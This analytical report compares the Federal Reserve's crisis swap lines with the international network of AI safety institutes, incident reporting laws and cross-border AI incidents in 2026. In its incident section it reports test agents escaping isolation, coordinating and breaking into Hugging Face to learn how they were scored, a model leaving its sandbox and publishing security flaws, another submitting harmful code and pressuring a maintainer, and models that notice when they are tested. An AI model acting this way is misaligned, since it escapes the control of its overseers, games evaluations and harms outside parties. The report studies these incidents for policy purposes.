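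Perry finds the argument strained. A contract with the central bank that issues a currency is hard to describe as an open-market purchase. A swap requires a foreign account, but permission to open one does not authorize lending billions of dollars. The Federal Reserve Board itself took a narrower view in 1933, writing that such accounts were only for the kinds of transactions listed in the law.

The Federal Reserve could have asked Congress for a clear answer in 1962. Robert Knight, the Treasury's general counsel, advised against it because members of Congress had many ideas about the central bank and might have used a bill to make other changes.

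The Federal Reserve argues mainly that Congress has tacitly approved the swap lines. Congress has known about them since 1962 and has never stopped them. In 1980 it also allowed the Federal Reserve to invest its foreign currency in foreign government debt, which would make little sense if the Federal Reserve had no authority to hold foreign currency.

Perry replies that silence is not consent and that no single committee can speak for Congress. The 1980 change also came before the Federal Reserve used swap lines to rescue foreign banks. At a 1983 hearing, members of Congress worried that the new investment power might make the Federal Reserve a lender of last resort for foreign institutions. Federal Reserve Board member Charles Partee assured them that there were "ample safeguards" against using the power to help foreign governments in financial difficulty.

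The 1980 law is good evidence that the Federal Reserve may own foreign currency, but weaker evidence that Congress wanted it to lend dollars to the world in a crisis. The Federal Reserve's position has since become stronger in one respect, because Congress did not forbid the swap lines when it rewrote the Federal Reserve's emergency lending powers in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the lines had become widely known. Perry thinks even this falls short of clear approval.

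Perry would prefer Congress to authorise the swap lines explicitly. Otherwise, Perry suggests, the Federal Reserve should use Section 13(3), its power to lend in "unusual and exigent circumstances". This would require the agreement of at least five Board members, evidence that borrowers could not get enough credit elsewhere, and more disclosure by the Federal Reserve. It would give the lines a stronger legal basis but make them slower to use, and Perry simply assumes that a swap counts as the kind of loan that Section 13(3) allows. The Federal Reserve could also use the lines only in emergencies, which does not suit permanent lines, and a central bank with large reserves might struggle to show that it needed the money.

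### What did Congress know?

The Federal Reserve announced each swap line and its size, but not which commercial banks received the dollars, because it did not know. *The Federal Reserve's Use of International Swap Lines*, an article by the legal scholar Colleen Baker, describes this as part of how the lines work. At a hearing in July 2009, Bernanke told Representative Alan Grayson that he did not know which foreign banks had received the more than half a trillion dollars lent at the height of the crisis.

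The answer was awkward but accurate, because the Federal Reserve had lent to foreign central banks, which chose the borrowers and had to repay even if a borrower failed. Sheets and colleagues point out that the Federal Reserve could also refuse any drawing, even after it removed the caps. These protections are a good answer to worries about losses, but a less satisfying one for someone who wants to know whom an American institution helped to rescue.

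The Federal Reserve was more secretive about its lending to foreign banks inside the United States. Broz calculates that foreign banks and their American holding companies took over 70% of discount window loans during the crisis. Only two people at each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks could see the details. The Fed had a serious reason to be discreet, since bankers feared appearing weak and publishing a borrower's name could have started a run.

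Some of the planning also took place in private. An open-meetings law applied whenever four or more members of the Federal Reserve's Board met. Bernanke therefore often worked out ideas with just Kohn, Kevin Warsh and Geithner, according to *Bankers' Trust*. Geithner led the New York Fed and was not on the Board, so the group included only three Board members. This was legal and let them discuss half-formed ideas without alarming markets, but it also kept other Board members out of some early discussions.

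Congress responded after the worst of the crisis was over. The Dodd-Frank Act ordered the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to carry out a one-time review of the crisis programmes. On 25 July 2012 the House of Representatives voted 327–98 for a bill by Ron Paul, a Republican from Texas, that would have opened the Federal Reserve's dealings with foreign central banks and its decisions on interest rates to audit. Opponents saw auditing interest-rate decisions as a threat to the Federal Reserve's independence. The Senate's Democratic leaders blocked the bill.

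All but one of the Republicans who voted supported the bill, while the Democrats split, with 89 in favour and 97 against. Broz estimates that a Democrat who received no campaign money from the largest banks had a 58% chance of voting for the audit, compared with 20% for one who received 1% of their contributions from those banks. This suggests that the Federal Reserve's independence depends partly on having political allies. It does not show that the money changed anyone's vote, since banks may give to politicians who already agree with them.

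The central banks now publish each central bank's total swap drawings every week, so the public learns about the lending quickly, though not which commercial banks receive it.

### Who should choose the countries?

A small group of unelected officials decided which countries could get dollars on the best terms. *Where's My Swap Line?* (Mehrling, 2021) describes the result as a three-tier system. Countries with strong enough credit get swap lines, those with acceptable collateral can borrow against it, and all others have neither option.

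When the FOMC discussed permanent swap lines in 2009, Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed and Janet Yellen of the San Francisco Fed wanted a larger group, because they feared that leaving out countries such as South Korea would hurt those countries' standing with investors. James Bullard of the St. Louis Fed thought it would be hard to tell Asian countries that they were too small when Switzerland was on the list, and imagined them replying that this was "an old club". In 2013 the committee made five lines permanent, and Japan's was the only one in Asia. Sheets had considered including Mexico in 2009, but he had left the Fed by 2013, and Mexico kept only its older and much smaller line.

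Excluding countries from the swap lines has practical drawbacks. Sheets and colleagues defend the lines partly because countries that have to rely on their own reserves will build up huge stocks of them, often by holding down spending at home. The same reasoning applies to every country without a line.

The Federal Reserve can reply that it applied the criteria its staff had set for the four emerging economies, and that Bernanke consulted the Treasury and State Department before lending to those countries. The consultation involved officials appointed by elected politicians, but it also gave the government a say in lending that the Federal Reserve normally controls alone.

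Congress could set the criteria in law and leave individual decisions to the Federal Reserve. This would give the choice of countries a firmer democratic basis without requiring a vote in the middle of a panic. But a bill about swap lines would also give Congress a chance to change much else about the Federal Reserve, a difficulty Knight saw in 1962.

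## What can the network of AI safety institutes do today?

Central banks could already create money and set interest rates when the 2008 crisis began. AI safety institutes have no comparable powers, and most of them can only advise. Their international network has ten members and works mainly on how to test models well. An emergency response would depend more on how soon the members heard of the problem and whether any of them could make a company act.

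### What an institute does

An institute's main activity is safety evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it behaves where it might cause serious harm. For example, evaluators may give a model hacking tasks to see how many it completes, or ask it for help with a biological weapon to see whether it refuses. Institutes also do research, help develop standards and connect governments with industry, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024).

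The idea came from Britain, which announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted the first global summit on AI safety. The United States announced an institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues found that all three were technical government bodies with a clear focus on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

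An institute without powers has to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it wants to test. This close relationship has been productive, but some analysts worried that it could make the institutes less impartial. Others thought the institutes duplicated the work of existing standards bodies.

In 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart, which is part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

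### From Seoul to San Diego

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The statement was a political promise that no parliament had to ratify. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. According to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), the participants committed to share research findings, their own test results and technical tools "as appropriate". The phrase let each member decide what to share.

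In December 2025 the members met again in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became Network Coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American bodies had already done with theirs. It describes the network's work more accurately, because the members mostly compare and improve testing methods.

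The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but take part only through the EU.

China is the most important non-member, because its companies build some of the world's most capable models. A Chinese AI Safety Network exists, but Araujo and colleagues found that it had little government involvement and published little about its work. A British official who wanted to warn the Chinese government about a dangerous model would therefore have to use a channel outside NAAIMES.

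The members also differ greatly in what they can find out. Britain and the United States have leading AI companies in their jurisdictions, which gives their institutes more direct access to information. Kenya or Australia would depend largely on what the British and American institutes chose to share.

### Joint tests and shared guidance

The members have carried out several joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a trial run on a single model before the San Francisco meeting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* called it a proof of concept, meant to begin clarifying how institutes in different countries should test together.

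The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists six other participants. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, so an institute that tests only in English could miss the problem. The members later agreed that evaluators should check performance across languages and cultures, because how safeguards work may vary from place to place.

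In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on AI agents, which can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. It covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes. The nine participants named in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* do not include the United States.

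One finding was that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is trying to trick them. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* suggests that an agent may not understand how sensitive the information is or who will read it, or may make something up. Automated and human graders also sometimes disagreed about whether an agent had done well. Singapore's institute then explored these problems with a partner, using more realistic tasks.

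Differences in testing method can change the result. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will usually report that the model failed. If another institute allows ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Both institutes have tested the model properly, but their governments could draw opposite conclusions about the danger. In an emergency, the governments would lose time working out why the reports disagreed.

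After the San Diego meeting, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what the members agreed on. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, state how uncertain the results are, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The members had not settled how much evaluators should publish about dangerous capabilities, or how best to test a complete AI system instead of the model alone.

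The network finished its first best practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes guidance on four subjects:

1. How to set the objective of an evaluation and choose suitable tests for it.
2. How to keep results comparable, both when the model produces its answers and when evaluators score them.
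3. How to draw out the model's full ability, which evaluators call capability elicitation.
4. How to run the evaluation, keep records and find errors.

The guidance is for third-party evaluators, organisations outside both government and the company that built the model. It took about seven months from the San Diego meeting, whereas bank supervisors needed years for Basel III. But the network's advice is voluntary, so there was much less to argue about.

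Individual members also wrote papers on the questions left open in San Diego. The French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision the test is for and which results would change it. It recommended starting with lightweight tests and going deeper only if those find something worrying. The paper is about ordinary work, but its advice may be the most useful the network has produced for an emergency, when a minister might need a rough answer the same day.

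### A coordinator but no emergency desk

The network's published announcements describe a coordinator, meetings, testing exercises and guidance. They do not mention a permanent secretariat, a shared budget, an officer on call or a procedure for emergencies. By comparison, the Financial Stability Board has a small secretariat.

The members met in San Francisco in November 2024, Vancouver in July 2025, San Diego in December 2025 and Seoul in July 2026. They also planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. They meet two or three times a year, slightly more often than the old Financial Stability Forum did and much less often than the central bank governors in Basel. Between meetings, their staff work together on the joint exercises.

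Because of these contacts, an evaluator in Singapore probably knows whom to call in London. As coordinator, Britain helps shape the network's approach to measurement, and in 2026 the role included leading the work on best practice. But Britain's announcement of the role does not give it authority to act for the other members. By contrast, the Foreign Currency Subcommittee could open a swap line in 2008 because the FOMC had voted to let it.

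### Who can order a company to act?

If the network cannot give orders, its members might still be able to. Four of them show how widely their powers vary.

| Member | Access to models | Funding, as of October 2024 | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with the company | £100 million until 2030 | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement with the company | $10 million for 2024/25 | None |
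| EU AI Office | Can demand access under the EU's AI Act | €46.5 million to set up the office | Can lead to restrictions, withdrawal and fines |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | By agreement with the company | Unclear | None |

The funding figures come from Araujo and colleagues and are two years old, but they show roughly how the institutes differed at the start. In 2024 the British institute employed dozens of researchers, while the American one had around a dozen staff, so the country with the most important AI companies had one of the smaller institutes.

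The British, American and Japanese bodies can test a model, warn a minister and try to persuade the company that developed it, but they cannot order the company to hand over a model, postpone a release or shut down a system. The American centre would have to turn to another part of the government for that, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law letting federal officials block a dangerous model. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and official advice and sets no penalties for companies that ignore it.

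The AI Office is different because it is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act. Araujo and colleagues described its mandate as much broader and stronger than those of the early institutes. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

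The European Commission's powers are the nearest thing in the network to the legal powers that central banks held in 2008, though they are slower and narrower. The Commission has to gather evidence and justify its decision, and the company can challenge it in court. The power to withdraw a model applies to the European market, so it would probably be of little use against a model that an American company uses only internally.

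### How soon a government hears

An institute can respond to an incident only after hearing about it. A company can choose to tell an institute the same day, but the law limits how long the company can wait. California, New York and the EU have each adopted deadlines for developers of the most capable models to report incidents.

| Jurisdiction | Deadline | Who receives the report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
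| California (SB 53) | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour reports a suitable authority such as the police | Since January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 72 hours | The state government | From 1 January 2027 |
| European Union (AI Act) | "Without undue delay", with limits of 2 to 15 days in a voluntary code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty since August 2025, Commission enforcement from August 2026 |

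The European code of practice sets the deadline for reporting an incident according to the harm. A developer that has signed the code must send a first report within two days if its model may have caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. The limit is ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

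California ordinarily gives developers fifteen days to report an incident, which is a long time in a crisis. In 2008 the Federal Reserve raised the limit on its swap lines more than ninefold in the fourteen days after Lehman failed.

The legal deadline also doesn't account for some of the delay. The developer first has to notice the incident and decide that it meets the legal definition. In California, the report then goes to a state emergency office that is not part of the network. State officials may pass it to the federal government, and the federal AI centre could then tell its counterparts abroad, but both steps are optional. The European route is shorter because the AI Office receives the report and also represents the EU in NAAIMES.

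### What members can tell each other

An institute that learns of an incident has to decide whom to tell. Thurnherr examined this decision for the British and American institutes, which have the most to share. Sharing information openly would help the other members contribute to research and agree on the risks. Common standards would reduce conflicting demands on developers and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules.

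But secrets are more likely to leak when more people know them. A rival government could use leaked technical details to catch up with the leading companies, and criminals could learn how to draw a dangerous capability out of a model. Even a test result can help them by showing which approach is worth trying. Companies might also stop sharing information with an institute that passed on their secrets, and an institute without legal powers could not replace that information.

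Thurnherr proposed that the institutes sort information into three groups before sharing any of it. The grouping depends on whether the information contains sensitive or proprietary material and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security.

| What to do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Definitions of an AI incident, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, lessons about running an institute |
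| Decide case by case | Test results for models already released, detailed test methods, unfinished research, forecasts of future capabilities |
| Do not share with the whole network by default | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, test results for unreleased models, access to those models, model weights |

Much of what members would want to know in an emergency falls into the last group. If hackers stole the weights of an American company's best model, an early warning would help the other institutes prepare for attacks that used the model. Thurnherr acknowledged this benefit, but judged that the network as it then stood was not the best place for such sensitive reports. The American centre might give the details to one or two trusted allies and send the rest a shorter notice.

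This is sensible advice for ordinary times, and Thurnherr presented it as tentative. It is less convincing for an emergency, which the proposal does not treat separately. Once thieves have a model, keeping the theft secret protects much less, and leaving other governments unprepared does more harm. The advice would also change if institutes gained the power to demand information, since they would then depend less on the companies' goodwill.

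The definition of an incident is in the first group, so members could discuss it with little risk. A shared definition would save them from arguing during an emergency about whether an event was serious enough to report.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Two agreements in the autumn of 2026 dealt more directly with warnings. On 25 September, as President Trump and President Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (The New Indian Express, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

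They also created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which match closely except in their term for the technology. The White House used Trump's preferred phrase, "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council kept "AI".

Before travelling to China in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected to discuss human authority over important decisions and pre-release checks on advanced systems, though China's public summary did not list those subjects.

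EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government's public statements explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. For example, if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network without instructions, Chinese officials would see only an intrusion from the United States. A quick call might calm them, but only if the Americans thought the incident worth reporting and the Chinese believed the explanation.

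Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information and warned that distrust could hold the work back. That distrust was evident the same month, when the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention the incident channel, so it is unclear from the article whether the channel was working by then. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

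The channel could become valuable because it connects the two countries with the strongest AI companies, which NAAIMES cannot do. In late 2026, though, it was still mainly an agreement to build one, whereas the central banks' swap lines were contracts with settled terms.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

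The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They describe rapid alert systems as essential for stopping one failure from causing others, and want to build on existing arrangements for responding to cyberattacks. Governments and companies are to align how they classify incidents and share timely information about serious ones, including cases where people lose control of an AI system. The signatories also want to share signs of serious harm before it happens.

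The commitment is weaker on how the signatories would cooperate. They agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", but set no deadline for sending a warning and named nobody to receive it. The declaration is soft law, and much of its effect will depend on what each government does next.

It names NAAIMES in the part on testing, where the signatory governments recognise that the network can help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare and more widely available. The part on early warning does not mention the network. The governments therefore endorsed the work NAAIMES already does but did not make it responsible for alerts.

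The companies made more specific promises. They said they would disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and maintain ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise could matter a great deal in an emergency because the British, American and Japanese institutes have no power to order a shutdown, though each company would still decide when to shut down its own models.

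Of the ten NAAIMES members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed. The United States did not, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. British or French officials who received a warning from OpenAI could pass it to the US government only through their ordinary contacts there.

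## How did governments coordinate in the AI incidents of 2026?

The Paris Declaration and the channel between Washington and Beijing date from the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year, governments had faced three AI incidents that affected more than one country, and a fourth became public in December. These incidents give a rough idea of how soon governments hear about a problem and whom they tell.

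| Episode | When the problem came to light | When a government learned of it | First known step across borders | What AI institutes did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic announced the model on 7 April | Unclear, but US officials met bankers that week | Talks at the IMF and World Bank meetings from 13 April | The British institute tested the model |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
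| Attack during a British test | July | At once, because a government institute ran the test | Reports by the institute and Anthropic in October | The British institute ran the test and investigated |
| Weaknesses in encryption | "In recent months", according to the companies | "Promptly", with no date given | The United States briefed Britain by 3 December | Unclear |

### Claude Mythos and the banks

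On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software largely on its own. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), reports that Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model also scored 100% on a standard test of hacking ability, so that test could no longer measure how much better the next model was.

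Banks had particular reason to worry because they share so much software. Adrian and colleagues argue that the main danger is that AI could help attackers find a weakness in a widely used program and exploit it at many institutions at once, not that it could create a new kind of attack. Suppose that each of three banks has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given week. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all three fail in the same week is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the only cause is a failure at a cloud company that all three use, the chance is one in a hundred.

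American officials reacted within days. According to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell and the heads of some of the largest Wall Street banks. Anthropic had given about 40 companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, access to its Mythos model so they could start repairing their systems. Some American authorities reportedly had access too. It is unclear when Anthropic first told any government what the model could do.

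Finance ministers and central bankers from other countries could discuss Mythos in person almost immediately, because the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank opened in Washington on 13 April. The day before, IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva warned that the global monetary system was not ready for the risks of AI (AFP's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026)). Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), said in New York that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

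News reports differ on whether Mythos dominated the week's discussions. The Irish Times wrote that it did, whereas The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026) reported that the war in the Middle East did, and that officials had more questions than answers about Mythos. Either way, it helped that the officials were already scheduled to meet that week. The G7 ministers had a similar advantage in October 2008.

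Some officials wanted a coordinated international response, but others doubted that governments could manage one while they were so divided. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said no framework existed for governing such models. Bailey said that governments risk aiming at the wrong problem and distorting the technology if they write rules too early, and risk losing control of it if they wait too long.

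Bank supervisors had a more urgent problem than Bailey's dilemma about rules for AI companies. Most European regulators had not been able to test Mythos, and some said they did not know what it could do. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said the authority was still considering the right response. Fixing this did not require a new rule, because Anthropic could have given the regulators access, or a government that had access could have told them what it had found.

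Britain's AI Security Institute did test Mythos and, according to Adrian and colleagues, confirmed that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without human help. This was the most useful thing an AI institute is known to have done in any of the four episodes, because it gave a government an assessment that did not depend on the company's claims. The complaints in Washington suggest that European bank supervisors had not received a comparable assessment.

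### The Financial Stability Board's response

Bailey asked Anthropic to brief the FSB's members on Mythos. Palyekar and Parashuraman reported the plan for Reuters on 18 May, 41 days after Anthropic announced the model. The FSB's members include China, as FStech's *Anthropic to brief financial watchdog on AI cyber risks* notes, so a briefing could reach a government outside the network of AI institutes. But it would go to finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, not directly to the agencies that defend countries against hackers.

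The FSB published its first assessment of AI in 2017, but its work had mostly focused on a different problem. In November 2024 it listed four weaknesses that could threaten the financial system: dependence on a few suppliers, markets that move together because firms use similar models, cyberattacks, and poor models or data. A report in 2025 suggested how national authorities could monitor them.

On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board proposed twelve practices for banks and other financial firms that use AI. Four were about how a firm's leaders should oversee AI, six about developing and using it, and two about cyber risks, other technology risks and outside suppliers. The board took comments until 22 July.

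Before Anthropic announced Mythos, the FSB had already promised a report on the practices it proposed in June. The FSB said that these practices were "not developed to address" the recent risks from frontier models, although some would help, and that they were not an international standard. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve, who chaired the committee responsible, said that members had worked on an accelerated timetable. The final version went to the G20 in October, four months after the draft.

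Bailey addressed frontier models in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 31 August, 146 days after the Mythos announcement. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes his warning that the risks "will not respect national borders". He called cyberattacks the most immediate concern and asked governments to make the safe release of advanced models a priority.

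Bailey also told financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once, and to be able to rebuild essential systems and data from scratch (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern' to global financial system*). Martin compares this with a scenario in Britain's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite financial data and recovery takes years. A cyberattack could cause a bank run if people stopped trusting their account balances.

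The FSB itself took little action alongside the letter. The FSB (2026) said it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". Its members can check whether banks would recover from an attack, but the FSB has no authority over a company such as Anthropic. Bailey was in effect asking finance ministers to persuade other parts of their governments to act.

*FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that AI remains on the FSB's agenda for 2027. When FSB members met in Basel on 16–17 November, they also discussed the more familiar financial risk that companies borrowing heavily to invest in AI might default if it earned less than they expected, according to the Japanese news report *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

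### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, some of them broke into a real target, Hugging Face, a platform that developers in many countries use to share AI models. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated with each other, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

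Governments had already had at least one public warning that a test could affect outsiders. In June, Adrian and colleagues described how Mythos got out of an isolated environment during a controlled test and published details of security flaws without being told to.

It is unclear when OpenAI discovered the break-in, when it told the US government, or whether American officials warned other countries. If the attack was reportable under California's law, OpenAI had fifteen days to tell the state. California sued the company on 16 November, arguing that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A lawsuit four months later may make companies more careful, but it cannot help other governments respond to the attack.

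METR's report may have done more to inform foreign governments than any official channel. It gave all of them the same facts at the same time, within weeks of the attack. But METR has no power to demand a company's records, so governments cannot count on a similar report after the next incident.

### A British test goes wrong

Britain's AI Security Institute had its own incident the same month, while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted harmful code to a real software project and pressured the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

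A government body ran this test, so the British government did not have to wait for a company to report the incident. The incident was public by 1 September at the latest, when Martin's article on Bailey's letter mentioned it. The article also mentions unauthorised activity by models during evaluations at Anthropic and Meta, but does not explain how governments learned of any of these cases.

In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), for which it had replayed the scenario. It found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their behavior outside a test is harder to predict. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

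Three months is a reasonable time for research of this kind, but other institutes needed a short warning much sooner. They test similar models, and the warning could have prompted them to check whether their own test systems were properly isolated. It need not have contained company secrets, and Thurnherr's proposal already favours sharing lessons about running an institute.

It is unclear whether Britain sent such a warning, though it was well placed to do so as coordinator of NAAIMES. It could also have warned members when they met in Seoul in July, if the incident had already happened.

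### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended reader can recover it. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve in a useful amount of time. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

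The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. But according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), they will not publish the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they acted. The public learned of the discoveries in stages.

| Date | What happened |
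|---|---|
| Monday 30 November | Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical quantum attack against the newer standards |
| Wednesday 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption now in use |
| Thursday 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery |
| Saturday 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI said that the discoveries were theirs |

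Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) does not say when the Americans told the agency. They probably did so before their public announcement, since Whitehouse was able to say on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. The prime minister's office also endorsed the NSA's assessment that day, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

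Britain and the United States did not need a new procedure for this because their signals intelligence agencies, which intercept communications and protect government secrets, have worked together since the 1940s. The American agency is the NSA, and the NCSC is part of its British counterpart. The agencies already had secure lines and staff cleared to see each other's secrets. Martin's report mentions no AI institute in either country and no other ally that received a briefing.

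The public messages were less well coordinated. The three American agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", while a separate NSA notice described a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. Both statements can be true if only a powerful state could exploit the weaknesses. Whitehouse's remarks support that reading, because he expected the threat to remain a matter of national security and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

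Until Whitehouse spoke, it was also unclear whether the American warning referred to the research Anthropic had published on Monday. Even after the companies' statement, bitcoin owners did not know whether the discoveries affected the mathematics that protects their money, because nobody had named an algorithm.

This secrecy was reasonable, because naming the algorithms would have shown attackers where to look, and governments could recommend the newer standards without explaining what was wrong with the old ones. The same approach would not have worked for Mythos, since banks had to know which programs were faulty to repair them.

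Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to judge how quickly to act. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their move to the newer standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up at once. Britain kept its existing deadline, the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. These three positions may be consistent, since two companies can change their systems faster than a whole country and about 70% of British internet traffic already has the newer protection, but a government that had received no briefing could not tell whether they were.

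### Which channels carried the news

In every episode, whoever was testing the model was best placed to find out first. The tester was usually an American company, so other governments depended on what the company chose to publish and what the US government chose to pass on.

Intelligence partnerships were the best channel for sharing secrets. Britain learned enough about the encryption weaknesses to confirm them publicly a day after the American announcement. But only close allies can use this channel, and it works better for discoveries that governments want to keep secret than for those that thousands of companies have to act on.

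Financial authorities reached far more countries, including China. They discussed Mythos quickly because they were already meeting, but were much slower to agree on what to do. They also depended on Anthropic for information about the model, since few of them could test it.

The British institute took part in two of the episodes, each time by testing an Anthropic model. It is unclear whether NAAIMES passed on a warning in any of the episodes. Its members may well have called each other privately without this being public yet. Many details of the central bankers' calls in 2008 came out only years later.

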